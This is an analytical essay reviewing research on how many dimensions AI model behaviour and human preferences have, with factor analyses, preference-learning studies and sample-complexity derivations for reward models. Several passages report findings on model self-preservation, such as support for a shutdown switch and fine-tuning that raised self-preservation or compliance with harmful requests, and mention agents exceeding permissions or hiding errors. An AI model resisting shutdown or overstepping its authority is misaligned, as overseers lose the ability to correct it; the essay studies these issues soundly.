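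Petrova and Burden take the negative loading of self-preservation to mean that well-aligned models try less to preserve themselves. Their scoring seems to imply the reverse. In their example, a model scores 5 if it supports people keeping a switch that can shut it down, so a negative loading means that the better-behaved models supported the switch slightly less. But with 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to stand out from chance, so the loading of −0.113 doesn't support either reading. More plausibly, self-preservation is nearly independent of the general factor, in which case a model's good conduct elsewhere is almost no evidence of whether it would accept being switched off.

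### What else could produce a single factor

24 models can yield at most 23 components, just as 463 role vectors could span at most 462 dimensions. Parallel analysis also makes it hard to detect a second factor behind a strong first one. It compared the second eigenvalue, about 2.9, with a threshold of 5.34 based on noise with the full variance, although the first component had already taken 60% of the variance. Scaling the threshold to the remaining 40% lowers it to about 2.1, which the second eigenvalue exceeds. This correction probably lowers the threshold too far, since behaviours that barely load on the first factor keep nearly all their noise. The data leave open whether there is one factor or two.

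The general factor may measure capability. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, the correlation between that score and the general factor was 0.72. Capability could therefore account for about half of the factor's variance.

Developers' effort could account for much of the rest. If one company trained its models separately on each of the 37 behaviours and another trained on none of them, the first company's models would do better on everything. The analysis would then find a strong general factor, even though improving one behaviour never improved another. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, which is consistent with their closed models averaging 4.05 and their open ones 3.41. The 24 models also come from only nine developers, who use overlapping data and similar methods, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent cases.

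The judge may have contributed too. A rater who lets a good general impression influence every separate score creates correlations that aren't in the behaviour, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in language models that graded several qualities of the same essays. The leftover correlation between the grades averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges, though such figures depend heavily on how the scores are calibrated. In Petrova and Burden's study each behaviour had its own conversations, so a halo effect could arise only from something a model does in all of them, such as writing in a careful tone. They checked whether the Claude judge favoured Claude models, and found that judges from OpenAI and Google gave those models about the same advantage. All three judges could still share a preference for careful prose. The human raters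 and the Claude judge disagreed almost completely about which specific faults a conversation contained, even where their overall scores were close.

### Other tests, other counts

The number of dimensions depends on the tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed 134 models on eight published safety benchmarks and settled on three dimensions, which together account for 77% of the variance; a single dimension accounts for 47%. The first is strictness in refusing. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other (the correlation is about −0.7). The second, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness. The third concerns harm that depends on context. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dimension in MultiJail,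 a set of requests in several languages. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether stricter models also refuse more harmless ones.

The number of factors also depends on the statistical method. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, using the same eight scores per model. A third version, applied to the individual test questions, gave an upper limit of 22, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider too high because there were far more questions than models. They regard it as well established only that there are at least two factors.

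They also found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a pair still gave differently scored answers to a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 questions. Some of these differences are noise, since a model queried twice gave inconsistent results on about 3% of questions in one benchmark and 25% in another. But noise at those rates would probably not produce a thousand differences. Two models can have nearly the same summary scores and still misbehave on different requests.

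Tests of ability produce general factors too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found one that explains 66% of the variance among 591 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a general factor explains 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer finds one that explains 90% for 19 models on five. Krakauer warns that successive models aren't independent draws from a population. Later models are better than early ones at everything, so any two tests will correlate, even if they require different skills.

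A general factor may also weaken over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's general factor fell from 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, whose scores can have at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even without a general factor.

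### Consistent answers about oneself

A factor structure can replicate almost perfectly and still not describe how models behave. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item to 25 models, 30 times each. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but he judged that it had picked up small artefacts of the method. After comparing solutions with five to nine factors, he kept five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

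When Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, each factor's loadings had a similarity of at least 0.957 to the originals, where 1 means identical. But five factors reproduced the full pattern of correlations poorly. The usual index of fit was 0.646, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.95.

He then collected 2,500 answers by the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and its rated behaviour was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of language-model judges. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model,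 but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-descriptions came close to matching the ratings only for verbosity, where the correlation was 0.40.

An analysis of questionnaire answers finds whatever makes the answers correlate. If training has taught a model to present itself as a cautious assistant, its answers to twenty items about caution will agree with one another and stay the same each time, whatever it does when someone asks for help with a doubtful plan. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between answers and behaviour, using questionnaires designed for people. It compared models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tasks such as a gambling game. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction known from humans, when chance would give 50%.

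Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used records of 80 models working on tasks such as programming and research, rather than questionnaires. They found six factors, two in what the models do and four in how they write. Models differ, for instance, in whether they state a plan at almost every step or simply act. The factors barely correlated with the models' self-reported personality (the average absolute correlation was 0.11). However, they describe working style rather than alignment, since a model could plan carefully towards a good or a bad end.

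### Differences between models and variation within one

All of these counts concern differences between models, whereas oversight has to settle what a single model does across situations and after further training. Write the behaviour of model $m$ in situation $s$ as

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model is above or below it in general, $b_s$ is how the situation changes every model's behaviour alike, and $c_{ms}$ is how this model departs from the others in this situation. A factor analysis of average scores mainly shows the structure of $a_m$. The shared part $b_s$ vanishes when the researchers subtract the average of each column, however many dimensions it has, and averaging over situations removes most of $c_{ms}$.

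Models can have much of their behaviour in common. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action. Even where people were evenly divided, on average at least 83% of the models, which came from ten families, recommended the same action. Petrova and Burden also found agreement, and dropped the 27 scenarios in which all 24 models had scored alike. Such scenarios can't contribute to a correlation, but people who oversee a model would still want to know about any that every model failed.

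A substantial part of the variation in behaviour is also specific to one model in one situation. Zhao and colleagues began with 318 features of behaviour. For 179 of them, the same model behaved consistently when it repeated the same kind of task, but for 61 of those 179, the differences between models did not carry over well to other tasks. The researchers discarded these 61, which is right when looking for general traits, but they are among the most informative features for deciding which situations the comparisons must cover. Even for a feature that passed every filter, differences between runs of the same model could account for as much as 90% of the remaining variance.

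Researchers can study variation within one model by making many versions of it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen 24 traits, one at a time, in each of three base models. They used instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which gave them 73 to 89 usable versions of each model. Across 19 of the traits, three factors accounted for about half the variance, and the same three appeared in all three models. One runs from modesty to grandiosity, one from punitiveness to care for others, and one groups honesty with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

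That is good evidence for some low-dimensional structure within a model, but the factors leave the other half of the variance unexplained. They also don't capture self-preservation, whose largest average loading on any of the three was −0.07. Petrova and Burden's comparison of different models had a similar result. The analysis left out willingness to comply with harmful requests, because it covered only traits with a counterpart in human psychology. The number of factors also depended on how many versions of each model were included. With only the 14 to 18 versions of each model that had been fine-tuned to strengthen a trait, parallel analysis supported one or two factors. With all the versions, it supported three factors for two of the models and four for the third.

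Petrova and Burden infer from their general factor that training on one good property may improve others, and the experiment also tests this. Hunter and colleagues found that strengthening one trait did move the others, typically by about a quarter as much, but not always for the better. Fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and lowered their care for the user. Teaching a model to claim that it was sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some of these effects may come from the sample answers, which never display one trait in isolation.

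The side effects also depended on the training method. When the researchers strengthened the same traits by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, the two patterns of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42. The few factors that describe how today's models differ therefore don't limit how a model can change, because a new training method can change which behaviours vary together.

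## How many dimensions do human preferences have?

Researchers have looked for the dimensions of human preferences in records of people choosing between chatbot answers. Their counts run from three to about a hundred, whereas the LessWrong commenter guessed fewer than ten. The counts differ partly because the researchers were answering two different questions.

Suppose that person $i$ scores an answer $y$ by adding up its qualities $\phi_j(y)$, each with a personal weight:

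$$r_i(y) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(y).$$

The number of dimensions in human preferences can mean either the number of qualities needed to explain a pooled set of judgements or the number of axes along which people differ in how they weigh those qualities. If everyone gave the same weights to the same fifty qualities, it would take fifty qualities to explain the judgements, but no axis would separate people. If people cared only about brevity and warmth but weighed them in every possible proportion, two qualities would be enough, yet people would often disagree. The number of qualities affects how much data it takes to learn a shared standard, and the number of axes affects how much is needed from each person or group.

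### Twenty-one reasons for a choice

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for the reasons behind people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes between the answers of two language models. They kept 18,319 comparisons in English that had a single question and a clear winner. For each one, they showed GPT-4o the question, both answers and the person's choice, and asked for the likely reasons. This gave 4,469 different labels. GPT-4o merged similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity applied to 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%.

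Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the 21 categories represent more than 89% of the 4,469 labels, but the label counts they list for these categories add up to 2,752, or only 62%. They may have calculated the 89% by counting a label each time it occurs.

The 1% rule matters more. It excluded any concern that decided fewer than about 183 of the 18,319 choices, and 209 of the 230 categories dropped out. The study can therefore show that a few concerns are very common, but not that there are few rare ones. None of the 21 remaining categories is about harm, privacy or deception, probably partly because the request asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons.

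Covering labels is also different from explaining variance. If a few principal components capture 89% of the variance in a dataset, one can reconstruct the data from them fairly well. A label such as "clarity" only gives a reason after the choice and doesn't predict which of two new answers a person will find clearer. A single category called "better" would cover every comparison without explaining any. A stricter test would be to score both answers on the 21 qualities without knowing which was chosen, then try to predict the choice from the scores, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not run such a test.

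Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the labels with 50 people, who each looked at 20 comparisons. Participants learned which answer had won and ticked every reason they found plausible from a list containing GPT-4o's reason, four reasons drawn from other comparisons or categories, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, far more often than a random one, and "other" 8.35% of the time. This is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the 21 categories cover over 90% of all real human preferences. Participants were explaining strangers' choices, and those who had already found a plausible reason on the list had little cause to tick "other".

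The importance and meaning of the categories also vary by subject. People who asked about computer science almost never chose an answer for its humour, while people who asked about the arts did so more often than average. "Concise" includes compact code in one field but mostly means short prose in another. If each of the 21 categories needed its own weight in each of the study's 21 topics, there would be 441 weights to learn.

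The researchers also trained two small models on the comparisons in one category at a time. In roughly 40% of cases, the model improved significantly on that category's quality, and training on conciseness shortened answers by about 60%. But one model's answers became less clear after it was trained on the comparisons labelled "clarity". So even when a category makes sense to a reader, training on its comparisons may not improve a model on that quality.

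### Components of the difference between two answers

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for the dimensions in vectors instead of words. They used a fixed language model to turn each prompt and answer into a vector $\phi$ of, for example, 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. They subtracted the rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's to get a difference $z$, then ran a principal component analysis on the differences from 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. Each component $w$ served as a reward model that scores an answer as $w \cdot \phi$.

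They justify this with a derivation that links reward learning to principal components. When $\phi$ is fixed, ordinary reward learning looks for the $w$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(w \cdot z)\right] - \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1 - \sigma(w \cdot z))\, z\right] = 2\lambda w.$$

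When $w \cdot z$ is small, $1 - \sigma(w \cdot z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\, w \cdot z$. If the differences average to zero, the $\tfrac12$ contributes nothing, and what remains is

$$-\tfrac14\, \Sigma w = 2\lambda w, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[z z^{\top}].$$

This has the form of an eigenvector equation, and the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the principal components. Luo and colleagues write an unspecified constant in place of $-\tfrac14$ and describe the link as approximate. With the actual constant the link disappears, because $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues and the only solution is $w = 0$. The trouble comes from assuming that the differences average to zero. The average difference $\bar z$ between chosen and rejected answers is just what reward learning learns from. If one keeps it, the same approximation gives

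$$w = 2\,(\Sigma + 8\lambda I)^{-1}\, \bar z,$$

which is a principal component only if $\bar z$ happens to point along one.

For example, suppose the chosen answer is always one unit more polite than the rejected one, but is three units longer in half of the pairs and three units shorter in the other half. Length is then the first principal component, although it has no influence on the choice. Politeness determines every choice, but the difference in politeness is the same in every pair, so it has no variance. The components mainly describe how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, whether or not the difference affects which one people prefer.

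Some components still predicted particular preferences very well. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on pairs that differed in a known quality, and compared the best of them with a single score trained on the same data:

| Features from | Quality | Single trained score | Best component | Its rank by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% | 1st and 9th (tied) |
| Gemma, 2B | Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |
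| Gemma, 2B | User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 10th and 27th (tied) |
| Llama 3, 8B | Safety | 86.8% | 88.6% | 1st |
| Llama 3, 8B | Humour | 89.3% | 95.2% | 8th and 38th (tied) |

Choosing the best of 100 components by their test results makes that component look more accurate than it is. If all 100 were no better than chance, the best would still be right on about 64% of 80 pairs, which is roughly the size of the smallest tests. Chance can't explain the 96% accuracy on humour, but it could explain some of the narrower leads. The first component was the best overall for both models, but both had already been trained as reward models, and that training had presumably stretched their vectors along the direction of reward.

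Luo and colleagues also combined the components. They used five example comparisons for each quality to weight 100 components, which raised the average accuracy with the Gemma features from 71% to 90%. But 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 85%, so much of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. Using more than 100 components brought no further improvement.

The weights for ordinary chat fell mostly on the first few components, while those for safety were spread fairly evenly over all 100. The even spread could mean that safety judgements draw on many dimensions, or that no component did much better than the rest, since the method gives similar weights to components with similar errors.

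A judgement about one narrow quality may need only a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Of the ten most prominent features for telling truthful answers from false ones, four were directly about whether a statement is correct. This result covers only truthfulness and doesn't show how many such qualities people care about.

### How people differ from one another

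Counting the axes along which people differ requires knowing who made each choice. Suppose a table has a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, and each cell holds the log-odds that the person prefers the first answer in the pair. If each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the same $J$ base functions, the table has rank at most $J$. A base function can combine many qualities. If everyone weighed fifty qualities identically, a single base function would contain all fifty, and the table would have rank one.

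*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) learned the base functions from many people's choices and then estimated only the $J$ weights of each new person, choosing each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Ten to twenty comparisons per person were enough. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, whereas a reward model trained on one person's answers alone needed over 500. Using more than six base functions helped little when each person had answered 40 questions.

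Most of these people were simulated. In one data set, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits taken from seven pairs of opposites such as formal and informal, so the low dimension was built in. In the other, it played 1,500 real survey respondents using their profiles. The respondents' own choices were unusable because hardly any two of them had judged the same pair of answers. The figure of six may therefore reflect how GPT-4o portrays differences between people rather than how they actually differ. The reduction in data also depends on first collecting a large shared data set, which in the second case contained about 110,000 simulated choices.

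Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. Some chose it almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their few attributes may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

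*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a weighted mixture of $K$ prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from everyone's data. The paper proves that the number of comparisons needed per person grows with $K$, whereas in earlier theory it grew with $D$, the number of coordinates in the representation. For people in the training data, the proof requires the number of people to be at least on the order of $D^2$. With 4,096 coordinates that is about 17 million people, ignoring constants, so the theorem explains why sharing prototypes reduces the comparisons needed per person but doesn't guarantee that reduction for data sets of realistic size.

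In practice, far fewer people were enough. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method predicted new people's choices with 91.6% accuracy after ten comparisons each, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. But the choices in this data set followed a rule about length. The majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority preferred the shorter one, so two prototypes had to be enough.

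Chen and colleagues found that a single prototype already beat the best earlier method on real choices between generated pictures. They suspect the data contain little disagreement because annotators often work from strict rubrics, in which case the choices reflect the rubric more than the annotators' own tastes. Finding few axes of difference between annotators may therefore show how well a company trained them, but little about how much people differ.

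PAL also fails for anyone whose preferences are not a mixture of the prototypes, so the coverage problem applies to people as well as prompts. If the prototypes differ only in preferred answer length, ten comparisons can't place someone whose main concern is privacy.

Training a separate reward model for each group works worst for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) divided annotators of film reviews into a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. With separate reward models, the minority got clearly worse results until it made up about 20% of the annotators. Learning a shared set of traits from everyone's data, and using each group's own data only to learn how to weight them, raised the win rate by up to 20%. This works for traits the groups have in common, but if only the minority cares about a trait, the majority's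 choices contain no information about how much it matters.

### Preferences that go round in circles

Every model so far assumes that a person or group can give each answer a score. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first person ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle.

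The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. For each of the three choices to have a probability of two thirds, the winner would have to lead by $\log 2$, or 0.69. The three leads would then add up to 2.08, but for any scores at all

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

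A single score does best by rating all three answers equally, which means predicting 50% for every comparison. Collecting more comparisons would not improve these predictions, because it would only confirm the cycle.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same cycle to show what a more detailed representation of the answers can and can't fix. They divide a reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the representation treats different answers as the same. The agreement cost arises when no single score fits the preferences that the representation can distinguish.

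Suppose first that the representation doesn't distinguish A from C. B beats C two thirds of the time and A one third of the time, so it beats the two together half the time. The cycle disappears, and all of the error is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle reappears and all of the error is agreement cost. In both cases the prediction is 50% where the truth is two thirds, and the avoidable error is about 0.057 per comparison on the logarithmic scale used to train reward models.

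Dong and colleagues observed the same shift in people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and choices between chatbot answers. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they take this as a reason not to keep making representations richer. But a reward model with a more detailed representation can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. Adding dimensions while keeping the existing ones therefore can't raise the lowest achievable total, and the increase they saw probably comes from how they fitted the scores. Their result does show that some of the error will remain however many features a reward model has, because it comes from using a single score to represent preferences that differ between people.

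A different kind of model can represent the cycle. General preference models, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced, place each answer in one or more planes and compare answers by their angles. With a single plane, the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\lambda \sin(\theta_A - \theta_B)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. If A, B and C lie at 240, 120 and 0 degrees and $\lambda$ is 0.8, each answer beats the next with a probability of two thirds, as in the example. In tests on cyclic preferences, these models predicted choices better than Bradley-Terry models did. But the researchers built the cycles on purpose, from a data set called UltraFeedback whose labels come from GPT models. The tests show that the new models can represent cycles and leave open how often people's preferences contain them.

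Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, found that three planes were enough for one large collection of comparisons and that more added nothing. They interpret the three as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They say the best number depends on the data set. Three planes amount to six numbers per answer, so even models designed for complicated preferences give no evidence of a high dimension here.

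Umer and colleagues' training method, which keeps the planes separate, produced a model with a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against a fixed opponent. The same base model trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model of equal size reached 41.9%. But with two earlier training methods, the general preference model did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry (39.5% against 42.6%, and 39.0% against 40.4%). The advantage therefore depends on the training method, and can't by itself be evidence that cycles are common.

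### Chat answers and long tasks

Nearly all of these counts come from judgements that take a minute or less. People compared two replies to one question, two summaries, two pictures or two jokes, and mostly responded to style and usefulness. More than a third of the Chatbot Arena comparisons concerned engineering, technology or computer science, but people were judging single answers, not the work of a program that had run on its own for hours.

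Judging such work means comparing two records of perhaps hundreds of actions. One record might be better because the system stayed within its permissions, or admitted that a test had failed. Two chat replies to the same question rarely differ in these ways, so, as with the equally candid answers, neither a list of reasons nor a principal component analysis of chat preferences can show how much people care about these behaviours.

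When judging long tasks, people might differ along fewer axes, because those who disagree about humour and length would probably agree that a system shouldn't delete backups or hide an error. But their judgements could depend on many more features, since what counts as a system exceeding its authority differs between a hospital database, a bank account and a shared code repository.

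## How does the number of comparisons needed grow with dimension?

The number of comparisons needed to learn a reward function depends on its dimension and on how much developers know beforehand about its form. If the score is a weighted sum of known qualities, the number grows in proportion to the dimension, and a few hundred thousand comparisons may be enough for a thousand dimensions. The number grows exponentially when the score can vary freely between one kind of answer and another. In that case, even ten dimensions, which is near the low end of the counts from studies of human preferences, would require more comparisons than people could ever make.

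### A score that can vary freely

Suppose that $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe every answer, and that developers know only that the score changes gradually: if no coordinate changes by more than some amount, the score doesn't change by more than that amount either. To know the score everywhere to within $\varepsilon$, they can divide the space into cells of side $\varepsilon$ and learn the score at one place in each. The number of cells is

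$$N = \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

At an error of 0.1, three dimensions need 1,000 cells, ten need ten billion, and a thousand need $10^{1000}$. A set's covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of a given size that cover it, grows in the same way. The exponent is the intrinsic dimension of the answers, so the number of coordinates a computer uses to record them doesn't matter.

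No cleverer method can avoid this, because the score could have a small bump or a small dip in every cell, independently of the others. Describing the bumps and dips in ten billion cells takes ten billion bits, and each comparison supplies at most one. People's choices are also noisy, which raises the number needed to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons per cell, or 100 at an error of 0.1. A million comparisons would then be enough for only four dimensions. If we assume that the slope of the score also changes gradually, the exponent halves, but that only reduces $10^{1000}$ cells to $10^{500}$, which is still impractical.

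### A weighted sum of known features

Now suppose the score is $\theta \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of an answer and $\theta$ holds their unknown weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice between two answers depends only on the difference $x$ between their features. Suppose there is only one feature, and it differs by one unit in every pair. If the first answer wins with probability $p$, each comparison adds $p(1-p)$ to the Fisher information, whose inverse is the variance of the best estimate from a large sample. When the two answers are almost equally likely to win, $p(1-p)$ is about $1/4$, so the variance of the estimated weight after $n$ comparisons is about $4/n$. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 400 comparisons.

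With $d$ features, let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the comparisons. The errors in the estimated weights then have a covariance matrix of about $4\Sigma^{-1}/n$. For a new pair of the same kind, the average squared error in the predicted score difference is

$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma \cdot \frac{4\,\Sigma^{-1}}{n}\right) = \frac{4d}{n}.$$

Reducing the typical error in the score difference to $\varepsilon$ takes $n = 4d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features. For a thousand features and an error of 0.1, that is 400,000 comparisons. An error of 0.1 changes the predicted chance of a choice by at most 2.5 percentage points. Clear-cut choices provide less information. When the better answer scores three points higher, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.045, where $p$ is the chance that it is chosen, and the same accuracy takes more than five times as many comparisons.

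Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving out a small correction term, it is

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}\, n}}.$$

The left-hand side is the typical error in the score difference over the collected pairs, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Higher confidence requires few extra comparisons when $d$ is 1,000, because going from 95% to 99.9% only raises $\log(1/\delta)$ from 3.0 to 6.9. The factor $\gamma$ matters much more. It is the value of $p(1-p)$ for a lead of $LB$ points, where $L$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $B$ the length of the weight vector. If $LB$ is 1, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26, but if $LB$ is 10, it is about 485 million. The growth with $d$ is therefore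 reliable, but the figure of 100,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for scores that stay within a narrow range.

This $d$ is the number of linear dimensions, whereas the exponent in the covering number is an intrinsic dimension. The closed curve described earlier has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 100, and a weighted sum of its coordinates has 100 weights to learn. Low intrinsic-dimension estimates from TwoNN or Gride are therefore not evidence that a linear reward model needs few comparisons.

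### Features that someone has to find

Developers could use the 4,096 coordinates of a model's representation as the features. The reward is then a single direction in that space, but specifying a direction takes 4,096 numbers, and learning them at an error of 0.1 takes about 410,000 comparisons. The elephant objection therefore applies to data as well, because a trait can have a single direction that still takes many comparisons to find.

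The cost falls steeply if only $k$ of the $d$ candidate features have any weight. Naming ten features out of 4,096 takes only about 98 bits. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) proves that in this case no method can guarantee a squared error below the order of $(k/n)\log(d/k)$, so the ambient dimension comes back, but only as a logarithm. At an error of 0.1, ignoring constants:

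| What the developers know | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Which ten features matter | 1,000 |
| That ten of 4,096 matter | 6,000 |
| That ten of 2.1 million matter | 12,000 |
| Only that the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 features | 410,000 |

The third row uses the size of the sparse autoencoder from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment. A large dictionary of candidate features would only slightly increase the number of comparisons needed, provided that what people care about corresponds to a few of its entries.

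The paper's estimator penalises the sum of the absolute weights. It comes close to the lower bound under an assumption about the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which in effect requires the candidate features to vary independently enough to be distinguished in the data. Without that assumption, the guaranteed squared error is of order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$. For ten features out of 4,096, that means about 830,000 comparisons, twice as many as in the last row of the table.

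### When a feature hardly varies

All of these figures describe the error on pairs like the ones people have already judged. To see how misleading that can be, suppose that answers have two features, helpfulness and candour. In 99% of pairs the answers differ by one unit of helpfulness and are equally candid, and in the other 1% they differ by one unit of candour and are equally helpful. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

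If 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons provide information about helpfulness and the other 100 about candour, the standard errors of the two weights are 0.02 and 0.2 when the choices are near toss-ups. Learning the candour weight as precisely as the helpfulness weight would take a million comparisons in the same proportions. Testing on fresh pairs of the same kind would do little to reveal the imprecise candour weight, because the typical error on those pairs is only 0.028.

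Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's main theorem includes this effect. It limits how much average true score a trained model loses compared with the best possible model:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\cdot\;\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\bar\phi^{*} - v)\right\|.$$

Here $\bar\phi^{*}$ is the average feature vector of the best model's answers, and $v$ is a reference point we can choose freely, such as the features of a typical answer in the data. The last factor is the coverage term. If the best answers differ from the reference by one unit of helpfulness, the coverage term is $1/\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 1. If they differ by one unit of candour, it is $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. Since $n$ is under a square root, a coverage term of 10 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 100.

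Now let the 1% disappear, so that no pair varies candour. The second entry on the diagonal becomes 0, the coverage term becomes $1/\sqrt{0}$, and the bound is infinite for every $n$, although $d$ is still 2. In their full theorem, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao avoid the division by zero by adding a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal, at the price of an extra $\lambda B^2$ under the first square root. That doesn't rescue the guarantee. The two factors then multiply to

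$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n\lambda} + B^2},$$

which never falls below $CB$. $B$ is the limit on the weights that the developers assumed before anyone compared anything, so a billion comparisons would leave the candour weight as uncertain as it was at the start.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that if the coverage term can be as large as $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a loss of $\varepsilon$ is therefore of order $d\Lambda^2/\varepsilon^2$, and poor coverage can easily increase it more than a high dimension does.

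Some gaps in coverage are harmless. If every answer the model might give is equally candid, the weight on candour never affects a choice. In one of the paper's examples, the only two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies in the data, but taking $v = (1, 0)$ cancels it and reduces the coverage term to 1. The comparisons have to cover the directions in which the model's later answers will differ, but nobody knows those directions for certain when collecting the comparisons.

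The theorem also applies only to a cautious way of using the scores. The usual method fits the weights and favours the answers with the highest estimated scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four possible answers where this method loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. An answer that hardly ever appears in the data can get a high estimate by luck, and the model then picks it. Their pessimistic alternative subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score before comparing answers, and its loss in the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a rough substitute, because it keeps the model near answers that the data cover.

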